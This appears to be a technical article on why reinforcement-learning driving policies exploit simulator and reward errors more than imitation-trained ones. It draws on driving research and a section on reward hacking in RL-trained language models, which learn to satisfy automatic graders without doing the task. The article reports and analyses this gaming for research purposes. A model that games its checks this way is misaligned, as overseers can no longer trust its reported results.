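# Why reinforcement learning exploits driving simulators more than imitation learning does

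## Driving policies, simulators and two ways of training

A driving policy is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns what a self-driving car observes into steering and acceleration, or into a short planned path for other software to follow. Developers train them in two main ways. Behaviour cloning fits the network to recordings of human drivers. Reinforcement learning has the network drive by trial and error, almost always in a simulator, and adjusts it towards whatever earns the most reward. No simulator matches the road exactly, and a policy can earn reward by exploiting the differences, so that it scores well in simulation but drives badly on the street. This happens more with reinforcement learning than with behaviour cloning because its training signal comes from the simulator rather than from recordings of human drivers.

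### One junction, two training methods

Suppose a car is approaching a crossroads with traffic lights, in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green, it needs to turn left, and an oncoming car is about fifty metres away. The turning car can wait for the other to pass or turn first.

Policies differ a lot in what they receive about this scene. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a policy from comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. It takes in the last two seconds of camera images and outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give their policy a list instead of images. The list contains the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of road, the state of the traffic lights, the car's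 own speed and its next waypoints. Every tenth of a second, the policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles. Other policies output a path instead of controls. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) found no clear difference in performance between the two designs.

These policies assign probabilities to actions. The notation π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in situation s, for example, the probability that it brakes gently when the oncoming car is fifty metres away.

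Behaviour cloning (BC) starts from a set D of recorded situations, each paired with what the human driver did next. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper mainly from Waymo and Google, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

For every recorded moment, take the probability that the policy gives to the human's actual choice, take its logarithm, and average over all the recordings. If drivers waited in 900 out of 1,000 recordings of a scene like the one above, the average peaks when the policy waits with probability 0.9. The formula contains no reward, no crash and no simulator. (A little physics does creep in. Lu and colleagues' recordings hold the car's positions and not the driver's inputs, so they worked backwards through a simple vehicle model to the steering and acceleration that would have produced each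 movement.)

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no recorded answer to copy. A piece of code pays a reward R at every step, positive or negative, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash five seconds away counts about 60% as much as a crash now. Sisask and colleagues give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint the car reaches and subtract penalties for collisions (larger at higher speed), for touching the stop line of a red light, and for any acceleration above 3 m/s², among other things. At the junction, the policy sometimes turns first and sometimes waits, and training raises the probability of whichever choice led to the larger sum of discounted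 rewards. Human drivers' behavior there affects the policy only if somebody builds it into the reward or the training method.

BC trains in open loop, which means the recording continues unchanged whatever the policy would have done. RL trains in closed loop, where each action changes what the policy observes next. Real driving is also closed loop, so a cloned policy can drift into situations that its recordings do not cover, a problem known as covariate shift.

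BC does not need a simulator, but this isn't true of all imitation learning. *OPTED* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning driving policies, describes a kind in which the current policy drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and the policy retrains on those labels. For driving, that usually means running the policy in a simulator.

RL can hardly do without a simulator. A policy that learns by trial and error has to turn in front of oncoming cars, probably many times, to learn not to. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why almost all RL research on driving stays in simulation: RL needs an environment that permits unsafe actions, and it needs far more data than imitation. One of Sisask and colleagues' policies, for example, went through 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Chen and colleagues do cite one success on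 a real car, which learned to follow a lane on an empty street.

### Four parts that can be wrong

A simulator is several programs working together, and each can depart from reality on its own.

A simulator's vehicle physics determines where the car goes when the policy steers. Most public simulators use a heavily simplified vehicle, according to Chen and colleagues. A common choice is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator built on a game engine, has a fuller model with sprung masses on four wheels. If the physics leaves out the limits of tyre grip, a car can take the left turn at any speed. Sisask and colleagues had to add such a limit after early policies did roughly that.

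Simulators also have to model how other road users behave. The best-known rule for simulated cars, the Intelligent Driver Model, computes acceleration from a car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and a desired gap. This works for following a queue, but it is little help in predicting whether an oncoming driver will slow down for somebody turning left. Chen and colleagues doubt that the model can reproduce complex urban interactions.

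Policies that use cameras also need rendered images, and even small errors in those images can matter. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that most simulators reconstructed from recordings render brake lights and indicators as fixed colours, so a car may brake without its brake lights coming on. When they rendered working lights, the car under test behaved differently in a quarter of their scenarios.

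The fourth part is the code that checks rules and calculates the reward. It checks whether the car has collided with something, left the road or run a red light. Programmers have to define these events, and their definitions differ. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a car runs a red light if its outline touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by their policy in CARLA and attributed about 84% of them to this difference.

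### Kinds of simulator and their weak points

Object-level simulators such as Waymax and PufferDrive represent traffic as boxes moving on a map. They are fast, as RL requires, but they leave out much of real driving. They produce no images, so a policy never has to cope with glare or a half-hidden pedestrian, and their physics is often crude. Game-engine simulators like CARLA render the scene but run more slowly. *RAD-2* (2026), an RL method for driving, attributes a significant gap between these simulators and real conditions to their reliance on game engines.

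In log replay, other road users repeat the movements that a real car's sensors recorded. They move like humans because humans made the original movements, but they don't react to the simulated car. If it turns left where the recorded car waited, an oncoming car drives straight through it. A simulator can be both object-level and log-replay. Lu and colleagues trained on one of this kind, and kept each run to ten seconds so that the car could not stray too far from the recording.

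Image reprojection takes a recorded camera frame, estimates each pixel's distance, and shifts the pixels to show the view from a slightly different position. Goff and colleagues used this method and list its faults. It assumes that nothing else in the scene responds to the car, it handles night lighting badly, and it typically works only within about four metres of the recorded position. The visual flaws also grow with distance from the recorded path, so the image reveals how far the car has strayed.

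A more recent technique, Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a recorded street as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from any angle. The result is close to photographic near the original path, but the quality falls farther away because the recording car never saw the far side of most things. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for vehicles by generating a complete vehicle from a single recorded view. Image generators can also repair the degraded views, though Hu and colleagues note that these generators invent content where the reconstruction has no geometry.

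Learned world models rely least on hand-built code. A world model is a neural network trained on driving video to generate what the car would see next, given its planned movement. Heavy computing needs and accumulating drift are known problems, but the way these models handle crashes is more worrying. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a collision and had two published models, Vista and GEM, continue each video from half a second before impact. Vista produced the collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Often the generated car slowed down although its prescribed path did not, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed. The team attributes this to training data in which dangerous moments nearly always end well. Its own model, which was also trained on accident videos,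 produced the collision in 86% of the scenes. The team did not train a policy by RL in these tests, but a policy trained in a world model that left out nine out of ten crashes could drive dangerously at the junction and rarely be penalised for it.

### Simulator exploitation and what resembles it

Simulator exploitation is behaviour that scores well because the simulator differs from the real road, and that would score worse on the real road. A drop in score is not enough by itself, since nearly any policy does somewhat worse outside the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a sharper test, which compares two policies under one reward. Write J_sim(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in the simulator and J_road(π) for its total under the real world's dynamics. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

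$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{road}}(\pi) > J_{\text{road}}(\pi')$$

A simulator can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose that simulated oncoming cars always brake in time, however late another car turns across their path. A pushy policy that turns without waiting scores 10 in the simulator, and a patient one scores 8. On the road, where drivers need a second to react, the patient policy still scores 8, but the pushy one scores −40. If training has made a policy pushy, that policy is exploiting the simulator.

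Reward misspecification leads to behaviour that looks much the same, but the fault is in the reward, so a perfect simulator would not fix it. If waiting at the junction loses 10 points for lost time and a collision loses 20, forcing a way through scores better on average even if it causes a crash one time in ten, because the expected loss is only 2 points. The two options break even at a crash risk of 50%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend computing this kind of break-even point as one of eight sanity checks on a reward. They reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and found that most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 included reward terms for a style of driving instead of an outcome. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away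 from an erratic pedestrian.

A policy can also fail on the road because it is unprepared. If the simulator never showed low sun behind a traffic light, the policy may misread the light on its first bright evening, even though it gained nothing from that omission in training. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes this ordinary kind of transfer failure, where simulated and real inputs differ and the policy does not generalise. Many writers don't distinguish it from exploitation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026), for instance, treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one thing. The distinction matters because more training in the same simulator leaves an unprepared policy about as unprepared as before, but can make an exploiting policy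 better at exploiting.

The last case arises in self-play, where copies of the policy being trained also control the other cars. The copies can settle on private signals. At the junction, they might treat a slight slowing by the oncoming car as "you go first", which works every time among themselves. A human driver may slow slightly for another reason, such as looking for a house number. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports an example from a toy traffic game on a grid. Across 20 separate training runs, two incompatible customs emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent with one custom did badly among agents with the other. Neither custom is wrong in itself. This may still count as exploitation by the two-policy test above if the copies are treated as part of the simulator, but the mismatch arose from training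 and was not coded by anyone. It also has its own test, cross-play, which pairs policies from independent training runs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applied cross-play to driving policies that started from a cloned policy and stayed close to it, and found that they did about as well with policies from other runs as with their own copies.

Real cases often mix these causes. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, the stop line of a red light spans only the lane that enters the junction, and their policy sometimes drove around it in the oncoming lane. They call this reward hacking, which suggests a fault in the reward, but one could just as fairly blame the map, since a longer line would have prevented this without any change to the penalty.

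## Why maximising reward seeks out simulator errors

A policy's score in a simulator is its score on the road plus an error:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{road}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

The term e(π) is the reward a policy earns in the simulator minus the reward it would earn on the road. The pushy policy that turned across oncoming traffic earned 10 in simulation and −40 on the road, so its error was +50. The patient policy earned 8 in both, so its error was zero. Reinforcement learning receives only the simulated reward, which is the sum of the real reward and the error, so it can't distinguish an extra point of error from an extra point of good driving.

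Rearranging the terms shows when training will prefer a worse driver. A policy π′ beats π in the simulator if

$$e(\pi') - e(\pi) > J_{\text{road}}(\pi) - J_{\text{road}}(\pi')$$

The right-hand side is how many points worse π′ drives than π on the road. For the pushy policy this is 48, so it wins only because the simulator overestimates its score by more than 48 points. If a simulator never misjudged any policy by more than one point, its top scorer could be at most two points worse on the road than the best policy. But simulator errors are often large. Rule checks are pass-or-fail, so a policy loses no points for a collision that the checker misses.

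### The optimiser's curse

Picking the option with the highest score favours overestimates, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The bias comes from choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates, and it grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless projects, the highest estimate averages about 2.

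The analyst was disappointed but lost nothing by the choice, because the three projects were equally good. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider projects whose true values differ. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.) When they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best project 98% of the time. Small random errors would likewise seldom make running a red light look better than waiting, because waiting is far better.

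Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reasoning to robots. They trained policies on a set of n simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and so on. Write Ĵₙ(π) for a policy's average return over those n simulators. For any fixed policy this average is an unbiased estimate, but for the winner it is not:

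$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_n(\pi)\right]$$

The left side allows a different policy for each draw of simulators, while the right side uses one policy for all draws. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimisation bias, and they show that it shrinks in expectation as n grows. They used an estimate of a closely related gap to decide when to stop training.

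Averaging over more episodes only partly helps, because many of a driving simulator's errors are the same in every episode. If a stop line covers one lane too few, for example, averaging won't remove the error.

### Errors count where the policy drives

An error can only pay a policy that runs into it. The simulation lemma makes this precise. In the original version, by Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, the simulator has to be nearly right in every state: if all its transition probabilities and payoffs are close enough to the truth, every policy earns nearly the same in the simulator as in reality. No driving simulator meets that condition. Later versions weight the error in each situation by how often the policy gets there. With rewards between 0 and R_max, a common form, which follows from a more general lemma by Dann and colleagues, is

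$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{road}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, \mathrm{TV}(s,a)$$

Here d_π(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. TV(s,a), the total variation distance, is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next situations. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. The visits can be those on the road or in the simulator. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version with simulator visits, which training changes directly.

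The bound comes from considering a drive that starts in the simulator and switches to the real road after k steps. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one. How much this changes the expected return depends on how wrong the simulated transition is and on how much return the rest of the drive can earn, which is at most R_max/(1−γ). Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the whole gap between simulated and real return.

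The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, yet if the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, the formula allows a gap of 99. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that this kind of bound overshoots because, over a long drive, it counts more misplaced probability than there is. The lemma also doesn't determine whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the return. It does show that the gap depends on d_π as well as on the simulator, and RL changes d_π.

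Suppose a simulator is wrong in only one kind of situation, which makes up one in 100,000 moments of human driving. It will look almost perfect when tested against recorded driving. But a policy that spends one in 100 of its moments in that situation encounters the error a thousand times as often, so the upper bound on the gap between its simulated and real performance is a thousand times higher in the same simulator. Dann and colleagues include this ratio in their guarantees as a "coverage constant". If the recordings contain no such moments, the guarantees no longer apply.

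For a simulator learned from data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the bound on the gap into the simulator's error on that data and how far the policy departs from whoever collected it. A policy cloned from the same human drivers starts close to their behaviour, and cloning doesn't reward departing further, though the policy can still drift by accident. Plain RL doesn't limit the departure, and it rewards a larger one wherever a simulator error raises the return.

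Dann and colleagues tested how much this matters on standard control problems, using one simulator as the real world and a model learned from it as the simulator. In one test, they trained the model on data that under-represented sensitive situations, such as a pendulum at extreme speeds. The pendulum model's average error was 0.055, but its error in the sensitive situations was 0.178. Their method, which collects data where the model is most wrong, raised the average error to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive situations to 0.081.

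They then trained new policies entirely inside learned models of four tasks. With models learned in the standard way, the policies failed at three of the four tasks when run in the original environment. With models learned by the new method, they came close to the best possible return in all four. The policies' training algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the models. The test does not show how many of the failures came from exploiting model errors, since a policy may also fail because a poor model did not prepare it for the original environment.

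### A red light with two options

A car at a red light illustrates how reinforcement learning and imitation learning treat the same error. The car can either wait or take a path that the rule checker misses, much as Sisask and colleagues' policy drove around a stop line.

| Option | Return in simulation | Return on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: path the rule checker misses | 1.0 | −1 |

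The policy starts out choosing B 1% of the time, and no driver in the human data ever chose B.

A softmax policy turns learned preferences into probabilities. With two options, only the difference θ between the preference for B and the preference for A matters. The probability of B is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

The expected return in the simulator is 0.9(1−p) + 1.0p, or 0.9 + 0.1p. RL moves θ in the direction that increases this return. The slope, known as the policy gradient, is

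$$\frac{dJ_{\text{sim}}}{d\theta} = 0.1\,p(1-p)$$

At p = 0.01 the gradient is only 0.00099, but it is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so B's probability rises towards 1. If each update adds the gradient to θ, B goes from 1% to 2% in about 500 updates, reaches 16% after 1,000 and passes 50% about 80 updates later. The simulated return rises throughout, from 0.901 towards 1, so the training curve shows no sign of a problem. Over the same updates, the return on the road, 0.9 − 1.9p, falls from 0.881 towards −1.

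Behaviour cloning maximises the average log-probability of what the human drivers did. If a share q of them chose B, the objective and its gradient are

$$L = q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = q - p$$

With q = 0, the gradient at the start is −0.01. This is about ten times as strong as the policy gradient and in the opposite direction, so B's probability falls towards 0. None of the returns in the table appear in this formula, so neither the simulator's mistake nor the danger of B on the road affects the clone.

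*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reward function covers every situation and action, which gives RL an advantage over cloning. A car that has strayed towards the edge of the road still gets a signal to come back, while cloning gets a signal only from situations in the recordings. But this coverage also means that RL learns from situations where nobody has checked the simulator against real driving. Adding a penalty for departing from human data can stop B's climb early.

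### Four premises and how well they hold

The argument that RL will exploit a simulator rests on four premises:

1. The simulator contains errors.
2. Some of the errors make bad driving score higher than good driving.
3. Training tries the behaviour that benefits from them.
4. Optimisation is strong enough, and lasts long enough, for the policy to settle on that behaviour.

Few people dispute that simulators contain errors, and one sign of these is that they flag some real human driving as faulty. When Sisask and colleagues ran recorded human trajectories through Waymax, it classified 4.33% as physically infeasible, 0.61% as collisions and 0.32% as off the road. Noisy recordings may explain some of this, and a few drivers may really have left the road, but any path a real car drove must be physically feasible.

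It is less certain that simulator errors increase reward, because many of them lower the reward for good driving instead. Kuefler and colleagues tested their policies among replayed traffic that mostly did not respond to the simulated car, and noted that this produced too many collisions. Even a rule-based driver that should never crash collided about as often as their best learned policy. RL learns to avoid errors of this kind, so it may produce a policy that is too timid rather than one that exploits the simulator.

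Simulator errors that lower reward can still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose a recorded driver went through on a late yellow with another car close behind. A policy that stops at the light gets hit from behind, because the replayed car keeps going. Stopping therefore scores worse than running the light, so training will favour running it. Kuefler and colleagues addressed this by making replayed cars brake hard when they were about to rear-end the simulated car.

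Exploration is probably the weakest step, because a policy cannot learn to use an error it never encounters. If it picks option B 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in 100 attempts. Long training makes up for much of this. The policy that Sisask and colleagues found driving around stop lines had trained on 57 years' worth of driving, or about 18 billion decisions. If one decision in a thousand came at a red light, an action with a probability of one in 100,000 would still have come up there about 180 times. But a detour through the oncoming lane takes many decisions in a row, and half a detour earns nothing if the car still touches the line. Waiting can then be a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a large one would raise it.

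Even when a policy tries the higher-reward action, it can take a long time to settle on it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, in which the best started at a probability of 1%, the second best at 5% and the worst at 94%. Training first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. Slow training could protect good driving at a red light, because if the exploit scores highest and waiting scores second, the policy may keep waiting throughout training.

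That protection depends on the optimiser being poor, and researchers are working to improve optimisers. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) changed the policy gradient to give more weight to actions that are both better than expected and unlikely under the current policy. They proved that, in simple choice problems, one version of their method quickly escapes inferior actions even if the better action starts out very rare. They did not test it on driving, but a rare exploit that scores well is also unlikely and better than expected, so such a method would probably find exploits sooner as well as good actions.

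How strong the optimisation is depends partly on when developers stop training. In the two-option example, the policy takes the bad path 2% of the time after 500 updates and more than half the time after 1,100, when its score is also better.

### More training and larger models

Most of the evidence from 2026 on these questions concerns language models trained with RL to write code or answer questions. An automatic checker grades their work, much as a simulator's rule checker grades driving, and the models sometimes learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This evidence shows what can happen when RL uses a faulty checker, but it shows little about the effects of faulty physics or unrealistic traffic.

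More RL training generally brings more hacking in these studies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak automatic grader for answers to medical questions. Early in training, about 39% of the newly credited points were undeserved, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points as training continued. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which had more RL training. Because this compares only one pair of models, other differences between them could explain the result.

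*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how hacking takes over. It reports 325 RL runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and records the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. More attempts per problem made this happen earlier, as one would expect if exploration matters, and so did ordering the problems from easy to hard. A better order for the same problems allowed almost twice as much training before hacking took over.

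In Deng and colleagues' runs, a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach the halfway point than one that hardly hacked at all, and identical set-ups gave different results from run to run. This differs from the two-option example, where a rarer exploit always takes longer to become dominant. A low rate of exploitation at the start of training therefore gives little reassurance.

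Model size has no consistent effect on hacking. In the environment used in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size. The medical study found the same rise at three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Two other papers found that more capable models hack less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking fell as models grew, though the largest model still hacked 11.9% of the time under the best conditions. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding models on tests they could see and on hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models' scores dropped more on the hidden ones.

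These results may be compatible. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at the task itself, and training reinforces an exploit only if it earns more reward than doing the task properly. Cheating therefore adds nothing when the honest solution already passes every test. Option B at the red light is different, because waiting takes time however well the car drives. If the reward penalises delay, a perfect driver still earns less than one that evades the checker, so skill alone will not remove the incentive to cheat.

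There is little evidence on the effect of model size in driving. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with about ten times as many parameters as Sisask and colleagues' models, almost never ran red lights in CARLA. It scored 0.01 on one benchmark's measure of red-light violations, while their policy scored 2.20, although as far as they know Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalties in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues suggest larger models and longer training as one possible remedy. But Gigaflow also trained on maps in CARLA's style, and most of their policy's violations occurred because its training simulator and CARLA define running a red light differently. In their preliminary experiments, larger models were hardly any better at driving.

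## What driving policies have exploited, and the repairs

In the best-documented cases of driving policies that exploited a fault in the simulator or reward, no policy reached a public road. Researchers found the faults by watching simulated drives or by moving a policy to a second simulator with different faults. Neither method would catch a fault that both simulators share and that produces ordinary-looking driving, so there are probably more cases than have been published.

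### A stop line one lane wide

Sisask and colleagues want to run a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained their policies on a detailed map of the city's streets, with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and puts 32 vehicles, along with parked cars and pedestrians, in a square 200 metres across. A traffic light in this simulator is a coloured line across a lane. A car that touches the line while it is red loses up to 1 point, four times what it earns for reaching a waypoint.

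The line covers only the lane that leads into the junction, so some cars drove around its end in the oncoming lane. The training simulator could not record this as a violation, but CARLA could. About 16% of the 110 violations the team inspected in CARLA, or roughly 18, were detours of this kind. The rest were not exploits and arose because the two simulators define running a red light differently.

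The detour is a mixture of misspecification and exploitation, because either the reward or the map could be at fault.

The team proposes an extra penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red, but leaves this to future work. Lights in their simulator change at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds, so a car could enter on green and still be in the junction when the light turns red. If the penalty applied in that case, the car might learn to hesitate at green lights. Gigaflow's low violation rate with apparently similar traffic lights suggests that a policy will not always exploit such a gap in the penalties.

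Stop signs were a plainer case of misspecification. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and because yield signs are much more common there, the team chose not to penalise crossing these lines. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and in another 24% it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

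### Corners at impossible speeds

The clearest case of policies exploiting simulator physics comes from the same project's early experiments, where they cornered impossibly fast before the simulator limited tyre grip. Cornering faster gets a policy to its waypoints sooner, but at those speeds a real car would slide off the road.

A car in a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Its tyres can supply at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction. The highest possible speed is therefore

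$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

Sisask and colleagues capped each car's acceleration at μg and drew μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, without letting the policy observe it. A car that enters a bend too fast understeers and follows a wider arc than the policy's commands specify. In a bend with a radius of 15 metres, 36 km/h is safe at every value of μ, but a car doing 45 km/h slides in about 60% of episodes.

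They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without these factors, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The policies had adapted to one exact steering response and could not cope with another, which is a different failure from exploitation.

### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation, as robotics researchers call it, trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, with properties such as friction, mass or lighting drawn at random. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes the hope that a policy that copes with all the versions will also cope with the real environment. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), an early application to robots, the policies adapted to significant calibration errors in the simulator. For driving,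 Goff and colleagues simulate wind and delayed steering, among other effects, and consider this necessary for a policy that has to work on real roads.

Write ξ for one random draw of the simulator's settings. The policy now maximises its average return over all draws, and its error is an average too:

$$J_{\text{rand}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right], \qquad e_{\text{rand}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[e_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

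An exploit that needs unusually good grip increases reward only in draws with that much grip, but an error present in every draw, such as the short stop line in Tartu, stays as large as before.

Randomisation also helps only if the range includes the real value. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start by building a simulator and calibrating it to be close to reality, so that the random versions around it cover real variation. Sisask and colleagues' range of friction coefficients starts at 0.7, so it excludes ice, which has a coefficient of roughly 0.1 and is common in Tartu's winters.

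However, randomising over a wider range can make policies drive worse. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) tested racing policies over 20 laps for each setting. With more friction randomisation, the cars stayed closer to the track but lapped more slowly, and strongly randomising every parameter at once could make driving worse overall. The study concluded that randomisation cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model of the car. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) also warns that excessive randomisation makes policies too conservative. Its method widens the range gradually, and only while the policy still succeeds often enough.

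Better measurement can narrow the range but not eliminate it. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists tyre temperature, tyre pressure, road surface and load among the factors that change how a car handles, and describes modelling them all accurately as infeasible.

Memory can reduce the performance a policy loses when it trains on a wide range of grip levels, because the policy can estimate the current grip from how the car has just responded. The 2017 robot study found that policies with memory handled more variation. Sisask and colleagues' Transformer policy observes only the current moment, so it has to choose a cornering speed that suits the whole range.

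### Traffic that makes room

Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters between two cars, both running their policy. One car was on a main road and the other came from a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63.

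The policy had learned to avoid collisions with its copies, but it had not learned who should go first. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait and may not brake in time if it pulls out. In CARLA, where the policy does not control the other traffic, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked and remained stuck, which ended the route. Two of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. The team names heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one of the main failings of its policies.

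This is the self-play mismatch described earlier, combined with a reward that includes nothing for respecting priority. More varied traffic would not have fixed the reward. The training traffic was already varied, because each vehicle had its own randomly drawn collision penalty and some drove recklessly. Vehicles in the lowest tenth of the penalty range would appear in about 19% of random pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions. The policy therefore had plenty of practice with careless drivers, but they earned no reward for respecting priority either. An explicit reward for yielding is hard to write, and the team has not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. They suggest adding human driving data.

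The policy's behaviour around pedestrians may be closer to pure exploitation. In training, pedestrians follow precomputed paths and never react to cars. In 64 test scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14%, drove across ahead of the pedestrian in 15%, and behind them in 71%. Passing behind someone is safe if they are certain to keep walking, but a real pedestrian might stop or turn back. Training the same policy among pedestrians who react would show whether the fixed paths explain its behaviour.

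### Waiting at a green light

Roach is a widely used RL policy for CARLA. At every step, hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and orientation for the car, and the reward adds up several terms for how close the car is to them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained with this reward sometimes learned to stop at green lights and wait.

The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed as long as the light stays red. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays stopped through the green phase soon receives the full reward again, without risking a collision.

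Suppose that a half-trained policy earns 0.7 points a second while driving, because it drives imprecisely. If it stands still, it earns 1 point a second on red and nothing on green. With the light red 80% of the time, waiting forever earns an average of 0.8 points a second, which is more than driving earns. Once the policy drives well enough to earn 0.9, driving is the better choice. This would fit what Jaeger and colleagues saw, since in many training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting. But one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because a slower approach made it more likely to catch the next red.

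A car would still earn reward for waiting in a perfect copy of a real junction, so this is reward misspecification. CARLA's long red phases only increase that reward. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a model for controlling simulated road users similarly raised its speed score by bringing most of them to a standstill. The remedy was to check the score against the share of stalled vehicles and against average vehicle speed compared with the recordings.

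Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's sum with a single source of reward:

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T$$

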